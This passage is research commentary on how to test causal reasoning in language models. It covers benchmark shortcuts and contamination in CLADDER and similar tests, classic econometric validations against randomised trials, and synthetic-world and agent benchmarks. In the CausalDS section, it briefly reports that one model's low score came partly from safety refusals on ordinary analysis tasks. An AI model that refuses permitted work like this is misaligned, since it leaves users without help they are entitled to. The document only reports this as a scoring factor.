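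Exceptions can still exist, but only at the upper step, from experiments to counterfactuals. Experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question in some special cases, such as when Y always copies X or when nothing in the system is random. Observational data alone are never enough to answer every interventional question, for any M. The exceptions have zero volume, but they matter in engineering, where people build deterministic machines on purpose.

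Experiments cannot, in general, confirm that a system is one of the exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that no assumption strong enough to justify every counterfactual inference from experimental data can be verified statistically, even by someone who can run every experiment as often as they like. An assumption is verifiable in this sense if a series of tests can keep the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit and, if it is true, become certain to accept it as data accumulate.

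Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, which compares M with every other causal model over the same variables, because assumptions rule out many of those models. In the hospital example, knowing that severity was the only confounder was enough to get 0.65 from the ordinary records. The theorem also guarantees only that some questions stay open. The data may be enough to answer others fully, or at least to narrow their answers to a range. Nor does the theorem prove that LLMs cannot learn mechanisms, since they do not train on observations alone.

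### When a test can identify an ability

Identification also applies to claims about an AI model. Here the candidates are rival explanations of the model's answers, and the data are the answers. For example, the model might work out the effects of interventions, or it might rely on associations. A test can distinguish these explanations only if it includes questions on which they predict different answers.

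When a coin decides who receives a treatment in a trial, it removes the confounding, so an AI model that ignores confounding will still answer questions about the trial correctly. A perfect score on 1,000 such questions is equally probable under either explanation, so it favours neither. A question about the original hospital table would be more informative, because the causal answer is 0.65 and the associational answer is 0.50. This is a conflict item, a question whose causal answer differs from the one that an association or some other shortcut would give.

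In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding such distinguishing cases and tested it on neural networks that read images of three handwritten digits. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left of the other two digits if it is below 5 and the right otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. The digits are also coloured, and in the observed images large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green. A network can therefore label every one of these images correctly by reading either shapes or colours.

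Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based label 26% of the time, as often as they would if based on colour alone, so the networks had learned the colours. More images of the same kind could not have helped. If two rules fit all the data but give different answers on 26% of edits, any rule a learner adopts must be wrong on at least 13% of edits when judged by one of the two. When the researchers gave one digit in ten a random colour, the error on edited images fell to 3% as the training set grew. Much like rain in the fruit market, the random colours changed one variable separately from another.

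To find out what a given network had learned, Khanzadeh and colleagues started with all the candidate causal models that fit its behaviour on observed images. Their procedure then repeats four steps:

1. Find the cheapest intervention on which at least two remaining candidates disagree. Recolouring a digit slightly costs less than recolouring it completely.
2. Carry out the intervention and record the network's answer.
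3. Discard every candidate that predicted a different answer.
4. Stop when no intervention within a chosen cost limit would separate the remaining candidates.

If the true causal model was on the original list, all the surviving models must agree with the network on every allowed intervention within the limit, including those nobody has tried. They may still differ beyond the limit. Testers often need only this agreement, which is a less ambitious goal than finding the one true model.

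In an audit of 18 networks, the procedure averaged 13.6 edits per image at one cost limit. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and in those cases every guarantee held when the researchers checked it against all the allowed interventions. The total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for trying interventions at random until reaching the same stopping condition.

The guarantee can fail without warning if the true model is missing from the list. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks in which the pointer digit reached the output by a hidden second route. All the candidates assumed that a particular internal unit carried this information, but changing that unit had no effect. The procedure still correctly predicted the effects of editing the images. When the researchers also allowed interventions on the unit, 97% of runs at the wider cost limit ended in a false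 guarantee. Because the candidates all made the same assumption about the unit, testing it would not have helped the procedure distinguish between them. The networks behaved as the surviving causal models predicted, but computed their answers differently.

Random checks are a partial remedy. Testing twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees. If the surviving candidates mispredict 5% of the allowed interventions, about 60 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

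The full procedure would be much harder to apply to an LLM. These small networks had one internal unit for each digit, and the researchers could describe the candidates mathematically. Nobody can yet list all the ways an LLM might reach an answer about a hospital. Testers can still list the rival explanations they take seriously, look for questions for which those explanations predict different answers, and add some random questions in case the real explanation is not on the list.

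## Can surface patterns produce a high score on a causal reasoning benchmark?

CLADDER, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for formal causal reasoning in LLMs. Its questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score 50%, and early LLMs scored only slightly higher. Recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, regularly exceed 90%.

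The rise could come from better causal reasoning or from shortcuts, which are features that let a model predict the right answer without the reasoning a test is meant to measure. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) conclude that shortcuts are the more likely explanation. They make a strong case that CLADDER contains shortcuts, but their evidence that the best AI models depend on them is weaker.

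### How CLADDER makes its questions

CLADDER is a program that generates questions from templates. It chooses a causal graph, a question type and a set of probabilities, calculates the correct answer, and turns the problem into English. Its ten question types cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

A question usually begins with a small hypothetical world and a list of which variables directly affect which. Then come the numbers. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, reprint an example about patients who may or may not take the drugs assigned to them:

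| | Not assigned the treatment | Assigned the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Have freckles | 30% | 29% |
| Take all assigned drugs | 18% | 59% |

Will taking all the assigned drugs increase the chance of freckles? This world also contains an unobserved variable, so comparing people who take the drugs with people who don't could mislead. But the drug assignment can serve as an instrument, like the rain in the fruit market. The estimated effect is (0.29 − 0.30)/(0.59 − 0.18), or about −0.02, so the answer is no.

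The program can write new questions at any time, so memorised answers are little help. But Jin and colleagues also published 41,748 sample questions, which have since spread across many public repositories. An AI model trained on these samples could learn patterns that recur in every new question the program writes. This is a form of contamination, which means that a model's training data includes test questions or others from the same source. Outsiders can seldom check the training data of commercial models. But according to Clarke and colleagues, Jacqueline Maasch's group saw OpenAI's o4-mini produce CLADDER-style text unprompted, which suggests some exposure.

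### Shortcuts in the questions

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and looked for patterns. In the freckles question, for example, anyone who noticed only that 29% is less than 30% would also answer no. Questions about average treatment effects can almost always be answered correctly by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the question gives as many as seven probabilities.

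That comparison is correct if nothing confounds treatment and outcome, but it fails on confounded data such as the hospital records. CLADDER can produce conflict items of this kind. Yu and Zhou reprint another question with the same layout as the freckles one, from one of CLADDER's deliberately absurd stories, which asks whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. Between the two assignment groups, the rate of low cholesterol rises from 71% to 76%, while the rate of having a sister falls from 48% to 8%. The effect is 0.05/(−0.40), or about −0.13, so the correct answer is no, but comparing only the cholesterol rates suggests yes. Such questions must be rare in the newly generated set, or the simple comparison would fail more often.

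The program's code contains other patterns. In "collider bias" questions, two variables share an effect but do not influence each other. Whatever the numbers, the correct answer is no if the question is whether one affects the other, and yes if the question is whether one does *not* affect the other. In the easy version of CLADDER, the directions of effects are also so consistent that a model can often answer correctly just by recognising the story.

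To test how well such patterns could predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, how these compared in size, and whether words such as "increase" or "not" appeared. It had no representation of the causal graph. It correctly answered 87% of the questions held back from training.

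LLMs can learn the patterns too. The researchers chose four open-weight LLMs that had probably seen little or no CLADDER data. Before training, they scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 public CLADDER questions, all four exceeded 80% on the new set, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94%. The largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but all four improved at roughly the same rate. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the LLMs were learning superficial features.

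### Do the best AI models rely on these shortcuts?

The fact that a shortcut works does not prove that a particular AI model uses it. An AI model that relied on the same patterns as the random forest should do well on the same types of question. Clarke and colleagues report scores by type, which make it possible to check this for two OpenAI models at a medium reasoning setting:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
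|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect among those treated | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The LLMs' scores fit these shortcuts poorly. Every collider question can be answered from its wording alone, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed three in ten. Comparing two probabilities would give nearly perfect scores on questions about effects among those treated, but both LLMs missed more than one in ten. On deterministic counterfactual questions, which give rules instead of probabilities, the forest did no better than guessing, while both LLMs scored above 93%. The forest's shortcuts cannot explain those scores, though the LLMs may use other patterns that the forest's inputs don't capture.

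GPT-5.5 also scored about 94% on both the easy and hard versions of CLADDER. The hard version systematically reverses the directions of effects, so remembering the usual answer for each story would not have scored well on both.

In the next experiments, deleting the background statement and the causal graph from the questions lowered the scores of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This shows that CLADDER rarely tests whether a model has read the graph. It is weaker evidence against causal reasoning, because a model can often infer the graph from the remaining text. In the freckles question, for example, the layout of the numbers suggests that assignment is an instrument even without a statement saying so.

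Deleting numbers that the calculation needs had a larger effect, but accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. The AI models no longer had enough information to calculate an answer, so they must have used something else, such as the wording or their knowledge of the world. Perfect scores on collider questions would explain only about two of these points, because they make up 432 of the 9,866 questions.

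This result shows that the AI models can draw on something other than the numbers when the numbers are missing, but not that they do so when the numbers are there. A person who had to answer yes or no to a question about smoking and cancer without the figures would also do better than chance. Letting the AI model reply that the question can't be answered would be more informative. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this kind on passages about causes and effects, where some of the passages left out a key cause. When asked whether there was enough information to answer, 16 of 18 LLMs judged correctly more than 70% of the time.

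Clarke and colleagues found their most striking examples by deleting one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It was right only 8% of the time on a nearly identical question about different variables. These results are hard to reconcile with a stable calculation. However, GPT-5.2 scored 75% on this type of question in its basic setting and 99% with medium reasoning, so the fragility may not carry over to the reasoning setting.

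### The CounterBench puzzle

An AI model that has learned to reason about causes should also do well on a similar test from another source. Clarke and colleagues therefore also used CounterBench. The commercial models they tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 questions, each about five to nine events with invented names. In a simplified example, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Wrox. Wrox would still occur without Nuv, because Druk would then be absent, which would cause Plog and therefore Wrox. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions.

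*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores, between 76.7% and 85.7% for six frontier models. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% in that study and 50.3% to 51.9% in the other. Neither paper explains the difference.

The prompt may account for some of it. Clarke and colleagues used what they call a one-word prompt, which presumably asks for only a yes or no. An LLM without a separate reasoning stage has little chance to trace nine events if its first word must be the answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a standard prompt, 75.8% with one that led it through the steps of a causal analysis, and 89.4% with a more detailed procedure that included checking its work.

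That doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near 50% with medium reasoning, which should let them work through the events before answering. They may have given the same answer almost every time. Chen and colleagues found that three LLMs scored exactly 50% in four of the five categories for this reason. Or they may have read the questions differently than intended. "Nuv causes Druk" does not strictly say that Druk never occurs without Nuv, although the intended answer assumes it. Counting the yes and no answers and reading some of the reasoning would help distinguish these explanations from an inability to reason.

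The contamination account also doesn't fully fit the scores. Clarke and colleagues trained four open-weight LLMs on CLADDER questions, and the models then scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, so what they learned partly carried over. If frontier models had learned the same patterns from contaminated data, they should have done somewhat better on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier models do not seem to rely on the same transferable features.

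The forest's 79.1% is also odd, because CounterBench most closely resembles CLADDER's deterministic counterfactuals, on which the forest did no better than chance. Still, the forest cannot trace a chain of events, so its high score means that CounterBench must have surface patterns of its own. Until somebody explains these results, the near-chance scores are poor evidence that success on CLADDER fails to generalise.

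### Removing the names

An AI model might also answer from familiar words, saying that smoking raises the risk of cancer without using the numbers. Yu and Zhou's method, Caliper, replaces variable names with placeholders such as X1 and X2 and keeps the graph, probabilities and correct answer the same. An AI model that used only the stated information should do equally well on both versions.

The 14 LLMs tested had between 3.8 billion and about a trillion parameters, and were mostly asked for a single-word answer. On CLADDER's interventional questions, renaming lowered the average score of the five smallest from 61.8% to 54.2%, and of the nine largest from 64.2% to 57.5%. Among the small ones, the largest drop was on questions about average treatment effects, from 72.0% to 61.3%. Scores fell by 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 points on stories about smoking, but rose by 9 points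 on stories about water. This suggests that the LLMs were using what they already believed about vaccines and smoking.

But renaming also damaged some of the questions. One gives the chance of an alarm ringing for people who do and do not "drink coffee", then asks whether "drinking coffee" increases that chance. Caliper keeps "drink coffee" but changes "drinking coffee" to "X2 coffee", so the reader has to guess that they mean the same thing. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar but argue that it cannot be the main cause, partly because scores on observational questions did not fall. The small LLMs averaged only 50.8% on those questions before renaming, so their scores had almost no room to fall.

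On two other benchmarks, renaming also removed knowledge that the questions require. CRASS and e-CARE ask about everyday causes and consequences, and usually give no graph or probabilities. Caliper replaced every noun, and the average score of the nine large LLMs fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81% to 63% on e-CARE. A person would also struggle to say what follows from an event without knowing what the event involved. The drops show that the LLMs used the meanings of words, which is a legitimate way to answer these questions.

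Li and colleagues found the opposite effect when they replaced one real entity in a passage, such as George Washington, with an invented word. Accuracy rose for most of the LLMs they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 70% to 81%. The effect of renaming depends on what information remains. In this test, the passage still contained the facts needed for the answer, and the invented word may have made the LLMs less likely to answer from memory.

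Jin and colleagues had tried nonsense words in the original CLADDER study and seen almost no change in accuracy. Their program inserted the same nonsense word throughout an item, so the premise and the question still matched. An average over all ten question types could also hide a drop in one of them. And renaming leaves the numerical shortcuts intact, since 29% is less than 30% whatever the variables are called. GPT-5.5's 94% on CLADDER's nonsense questions is therefore good evidence that it does not need familiar names, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 is doing the right calculation.

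Reasoning models may depend less on names. DeepSeek-R1 lost 3.2 points on CLADDER's interventional questions, about half the average loss of the large LLMs without a reasoning stage.

### Similar questions with opposite answers

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, tried to make a shortcut lead to the wrong answer. They wrote pairs of questions about the same three events:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season? (No)
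- Will monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes)

One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A learner that copies the answer from the most similar training question will get the test question wrong. Other pairs reverse the pattern so that the form of the question doesn't give away the answer. For example, typing practice increases typing speed during "city budget week", but city budget week increases neither practice nor speed.

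The researchers trained one small LLM, Llama-3.2-3B, and tested it on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures:

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these questions | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers with written causal reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning gradually removed from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

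Training on reasoning steps helped a great deal, while training on answers alone barely helped. However, adding irrelevant sentences before the reasoning steps in the training examples lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points for the version with full written reasoning and 9 points for the version with gradual removal.

An LLM could achieve even the high scores through a shortcut. In the reversed pairs, one of the three events, such as city budget week, is unrelated to the other two. An LLM could use the presence or absence of an unrelated event, together with the form of the question, to answer correctly without distinguishing a confounder from a chain. Detecting the unrelated event requires only information about which things tend to occur together. A stronger version of CausalFlip would use three related events in both kinds of pair and vary only the direction of causation.

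### Controls for a causal benchmark

A simple classifier trained on the public questions should set the minimum score for an AI model to beat. That minimum depends on which inputs the classifier uses. Clarke and colleagues note that Lorenzo Pacchiardi's group had earlier ranked CLADDER among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts, based on surface features of the language. The random forest could also compare the probabilities. Testers learn most from the questions the classifier gets wrong, so they should report the AI model's score on those separately.

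Deleting essential information works best when "cannot be determined" is an allowed answer. Testers can also edit a question so that the right answer changes but the shortcut's answer does not. In the freckles question, swapping 18% and 59% changes the effect from −0.02 to +0.02. An AI model that calculates the effect should switch from no to yes, while one that compares the first two numbers will still answer no.

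Renaming should be consistent throughout the question, and people should check that they can still answer it. If the answer depends on facts about the world, the question has to state them.

Keeping the generator and its questions private would prevent developers from training on them, deliberately or by accident. Clarke and colleagues recommend this where possible. But secrecy does not remove shortcuts. An AI model could use the shortcut of comparing two probabilities without having seen CLADDER, so a private benchmark also needs a classifier baseline.

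Good performance on an independent test would be stronger evidence than another high score on CLADDER, provided that the test doesn't share the same shortcuts. Testers should try more than one prompt and publish the raw answers. When people can answer 97.75% of the questions and a leading AI model scores 50%, testers should check whether the model gave the same answer every time or misread the questions before concluding that it cannot reason about causes.

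## What does a test with interventions show?

CLADDER's correct answers come from a formula. In a more direct test, the model predicts what would happen if somebody set a variable, and researchers then set it and compare the result with the prediction. Economists tested their own methods this way in the 1980s, comparing their estimates with the results of randomised trials.

### LaLonde's job-training test

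In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work programme offered jobs and counselling to Americans with very poor employment prospects, including women on long-term welfare, former offenders, former drug addicts and school dropouts. It chose participants at random from qualified applicants. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), LaLonde calculated from this trial that the programme raised later annual earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men, in 1982 dollars.

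LaLonde then set aside the trial's control group and estimated the effect again, as if nobody had run a trial. The trainees stayed the same, but the people compared with them now came from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). For men, four of the methods gave these estimates:

| Method | Trial controls | PSID | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
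| Difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjusted for all observed variables | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly matters with the trial controls, but it can change the sign of the estimated effect with the survey groups. The PSID men earned about $19,000 in 1975 and the trainees about $3,000, and adjusting for recorded characteristics removed only part of that gap.

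Checks on the survey data did not reliably expose the bad estimates. One comparison group was 118 women from the PSID who had received welfare and were out of work. They closely resembled the trial's control group in earnings and background before the training. Estimates based on them passed the same statistical checks but were about $2,100 too high.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used a subset of 185 male trainees with two years of recorded earnings before the programme. The trial's estimate of the effect for this subset was $1,794. They estimated each man's probability of being a trainee from his background, and compared trainees only with male survey respondents with similar probabilities. Their estimates came close to the trial's.

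Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed the same subset with newer methods. With the CPS men as the comparison group, several methods again gave estimates close to $1,794. For the PSID comparison, Imbens and Xu first removed people without close counterparts, which left only 80 trainees. Every method then estimated a negative effect, while the corresponding part of the trial gave $306. With so few trainees, these differences were not statistically significant.

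Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, estimating the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training started. The true effect is zero, but every method produced a large loss with either survey. This suggests that the close match with the CPS men was partly luck. It doesn't prove that the main estimates are wrong, because the test has to leave out 1975 earnings and employment, which the main analysis adjusts for.

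The average also hid large errors. Across trainees with different backgrounds, effects ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the CPS comparison and from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data. An AI model could also predict an average effect correctly but get most individual cases wrong, so a tester should score each case separately.

### Predicting a subsidy that nobody had received

LaLonde's methods could use the trainees' earnings after the programme, but Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tried to predict a policy's effect from data on families who had never experienced it, much as David Wise had done with a rent subsidy in 1985.

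Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. The payments averaged $55 a month, about a quarter of a family's income. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) models how parents decide whether to have another child and whether their children study or work. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model only to data from the control villages and from the programme villages before the payments started.

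No family in these data had received the subsidy, so Todd and Wolpin estimated its effect from variation in children's wages. In a simplified version, a family has income Y if its child attends school and Y + w if the child works. A subsidy of s for attending school raises the family's income in that case to Y + s. The family then faces the same choice as an unsubsidised family with an income of Y + s before any child's wage and a child who could earn w − s. Comparing families with different incomes and wages can therefore show how parents would respond to the subsidy.

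This works only if parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages, an assumption that can't be checked with data from the unsubsidised families. It also depends on the control families not expecting to join the programme later. If they had expected to, the model should have fitted their choices worse in 1998 than in 1997, before the programme began, but it fitted both years about equally well.

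The model's predictions closely tracked the trial's results, as reported in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006). A later review, *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023), explains that a trial is a good test because randomisation gives both groups the same mix of unobserved characteristics, so a wrong forecast means the model is wrong. A correct forecast proves less, because two models can give the same prediction for one subsidy but different predictions for another. Todd and Wolpin also used their model to predict the effects of halving the payments, doubling them, or replacing them with a bonus for finishing junior secondary school, but the trial did not test those predictions.

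### Worlds where association and effect disagree

Researchers can test an AI model in the same way by giving it some evidence about an unfamiliar system, asking what Y would be under do(X = x), and then running the intervention. If the system is simulated, the intervention takes almost no effort to run, and its result cannot be in the model's training data.

The most useful worlds are those where the association and the effect have opposite signs. Suppose Z is hidden and

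- X = Z + U
- Y = X − 3Z + V

where Z, U and V are independent noise with variance 1. Setting X one unit higher raises Y by one. But Z is a confounder, like severity in the hospital, and regressing Y on X in the observed records gives a slope of −0.5. Every question about the direction of such an effect is a conflict item.

In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) built 50 test worlds of this kind, each with 5 to 12 variables, a negative association and a positive effect. Xun trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, from scratch on other simulated worlds. It had 25.7 million parameters and a vocabulary of 41 symbols. Each question followed a few records from the world, which were either observational or interventional. An interventional record showed what happened to all the variables after somebody set X.

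For each world, Xun asked for Y at five values of X and fitted a line to the answers. A slope above 0.05 counted as correct, a slope below −0.05 as reversed, and anything between as flat. Three networks, trained by the same recipe but each with a different kind of evidence, gave these results:

| Evidence given with the question | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
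| Mixed | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Because the confounder is hidden, the observational records do not identify the effect, so the poor score with them is not a failure of reasoning. Following the association was even reasonable, since it gives the right direction for most pairs of variables in the training worlds. The mixed score is more interesting because the network had interventional records and still gave the direction of the association in 19 worlds.

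Xun expected that training on more interventional data would help. In a preliminary experiment with observational records as the context, Xun raised the interventional share of the training data from zero to 100% in six steps. The predicted effects more than doubled in size, from 0.169 to 0.384, but they still had the wrong sign, and the share of correct directions showed no upward trend.

Xun got better results by deleting the observational records from the mixed context. Without retraining, the network then gave the correct direction in 7 of 9 worlds, and its average slope rose from −0.09 to 0.56 times the true slope. Doubling the number of interventional records while keeping the observational ones had no such effect. In a related test on 37 worlds, the network was correct in 31 with one observational record in the context, 22 with two and 17 with four. Xun concludes that the network could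 already use interventional evidence, but that the observational records had suppressed this ability.

### A network that always says "up"

Part of this has a simpler explanation. The causal effects were positive in both training and the test, so a network that always predicted an increase, whatever the evidence, would have scored 50 out of 50.

Xun checked for this tendency with worlds taken from CLADDER, where effects can be positive or negative. In 27 confounded worlds with a negative effect, the network trained on interventional records alone gave the wrong direction 24 times, and the one trained on mixed records did so 25 times. The score of 41 therefore overstates how well the network infers effects from interventions. The erasure result is also ambiguous, because removing the records that point down might just make the network default to "up".

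Xun then retrained the networks on worlds with positive and negative effects. In new worlds of the same family, the interventional-only network's average slope was 0.74 times the true one, which it could not have achieved by always predicting an increase. This is the best evidence in the study that a network learned to infer the direction of an effect from interventional records, but the network still leaned towards positive answers in the CLADDER worlds. The retrained mixed network gave almost flat answers, so it did not reproduce the pattern of a latent ability.

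### How often a perfect reader would be wrong

Each question came with only a few noisy interventional records. Xun simulated a perfect interpolator, which fits the best possible line through four such records. It still got the sign of the effect wrong in 26% of worlds, because the noise sometimes reversed the line's slope.

Asking each question eight times, with a fresh set of records each time, and averaging the answers cut the variance of the noise to about an eighth and reduced the perfect interpolator's error rate to 9%. The rate should have fallen to about 3% if the effect were equally strong relative to the noise in every world, so a few worlds with weak effects probably account for much of the remaining error.

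All the results in the table use this averaging. A perfect interpolator would then reverse about 4.5 of 50 worlds, so noise alone could explain the 4 reversals with interventional evidence, but not the 19 and 29 in the other rows. Without averaging, a perfect interpolator would reverse about 13 worlds, which a tester might mistake for a failure to understand a quarter of them.

### From 41 symbols to a language model

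In Xun's simulated setting, the results are fairly stable. Two more mixed networks, trained from different random starting points, each got 18 worlds right, and a second interventional-only network got 44. The interventional-only network also gave the correct direction in 12 of the 16 larger worlds where it produced readable answers.

A network 36 times the size, with 0.93 billion parameters, showed only part of the pattern. The version with mixed evidence reversed 14 of 44 worlds. The version with interventional evidence alone reversed only 3 of 50, but it was correct in just 14 and flat in the other 33. Xun could not tell whether the larger network needed more training or a different recipe.

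These results come from one family of simulated worlds and an artificial language, so the percentages cannot be applied to an LLM that has read about medicine and economics. The study does suggest an easy check. If a prompt contains both a correlation and an experimental result, a tester can delete the correlation and see whether the answer changes. A model that relies on the experiment should give the same answer both times.

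### Writing the mechanism down

An AI model can guess the direction of one effect while knowing little else about a system. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the AI model must write the whole causal model as a small program. Every variable is 0 or 1. The AI model sees tables of what happened under several interventions, then writes a rule, such as "Y = not R", for each variable that depends on others. The evaluator runs these rules under interventions the AI model has seen and others it hasn't. Rules that behave identically earn the same credit, even if they look different.

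This test comes close to checking whether an outsider could recover a causal model from the answers, because each answer is itself a causal model. The scores below are the share of problems in which the rules reproduced every table, including those for the new interventions. "Order" is a list of the variables with every cause placed before its effects.

| System | Order given | Order hidden |
|---|---|---|
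| GPT-5.4 | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Conventional search program | 59.6% | 53.6% |

When the task also hid which variables had no causes within the system, the best LLM solved 5% of the problems and the search program solved 56%.

The LLMs often recovered most of the graph. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and false arrows. But its graph was exactly right in only 28% of cases, and one wrong arrow can make the predictions wrong for every variable downstream. A benchmark that scored only the arrows would have greatly overstated how close GPT-5.4 was to a working causal model.

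Some failures on new interventions occurred because several causal models fitted the tables shown. Even when the search program's rules fitted all of those tables, they often failed on a new one. Batzoglou therefore added interventions to 100 of the problems until no known alternative still fitted. In this version, any rules that reproduced all the tables shown also reproduced all the new ones. LLMs still did worse when the order was hidden, so their remaining difficulty was finding rules that fitted the tables shown.

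The LLMs did much better when Batzoglou gave them a causal model that fitted the tables and asked for a second model that also fitted them, and for an intervention that would distinguish the two. GPT-5.4 did this in 84% of the hidden-order problems. Working with a known causal model seems considerably easier for these LLMs than discovering one.

The LLMs tested date from early 2026 or before and had to answer without tools. An agent that could run code might write its own search program and do as well as Batzoglou's. The worlds are also small, with no noise or hidden variables. The results are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can achieve with a computer, but the scoring method would work just as well for them.

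*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a 2026 conference paper, trains existing LLMs on text descriptions of invented causal worlds with simple on-off rules, instead of putting the evidence in the prompt. The LLMs learned individual mechanisms but struggled to combine them into new causal chains or apply them to scenarios with a new structure. For example, an LLM might learn that a switch starts a pump and that the pump fills a tank, but still fail when asked how the switch affects the tank.

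The paper concludes that LLMs take in local causal information without forming an accurate internal causal model. The failures are good evidence that the LLM lacks a single causal model it can use for any question about the world. But they are failures of behaviour, so the LLM could have stored the right connections and been unable to retrieve them for that question.

### Agents that analyse data

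AI agents that work with data usually have no experiment to consult. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests them on a task much like LaLonde's, in which the agent must estimate the effect of an intervention from observational records. Each world is generated from equations, so the true effect is known. The agent gets a story describing what affects what, a table of data and a computer for running code. If the story and the data do not identify the effect, the agent should decline to estimate it.

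In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Both irrigation and erosion also depend on how easily water passes through the soil, which nobody has measured. The subsidy is an instrument, like rain in the fruit market. We could use rain to find the slope of demand because the demand curve was a straight line. But only some farmers respond to the subsidy, and irrigation might cause more or less erosion on the other farms, so the story alone does not identify the average effect across all fields.

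All twelve agents recovered the causal graph from the stories almost perfectly. They differed far more in judging what the graph allowed them to conclude. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identified when it was not, usually because of an instrument. The following pass rates cover questions with a definite right answer, including whether to decline:

| Agent | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
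|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

Claude Fable 5.1's low score on the realistic exam is partly due to safety refusals. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues had removed stories that triggered refusals.

GPT-6 Astra came only fourth overall on the hard exam because its numerical estimates were overconfident. This problem was common across the agents, whose 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Three quarters of the misses were intervals that were centred correctly but too narrow.

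A high score here shows that an agent can apply causal knowledge it is given. GPT-6 Astra does this very well, and it is unlikely to be remembering the answers because the stories are invented. But the agent is also told which variables are confounders and which of those are unmeasured. LaLonde had no such information about how the trainees differed from the men in the surveys, and this was the main obstacle to a correct estimate.

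### Forecasting real experiments

The tester chooses the mechanisms in a simulated world, but the results of a real experiment can surprise even the tester. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

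This is useful interventional prediction, and GPT-4 cannot have done it just by recalling the results of those studies, though it may have relied on similar studies. If appeals to self-interest usually change people's minds more than statistics do, an LLM can learn that pattern from published experiments and apply it to a new experiment without representing why people respond that way. A tester could make it harder to succeed with such patterns alone by choosing experiments in which a small change to the treatment should reverse its usual effect.

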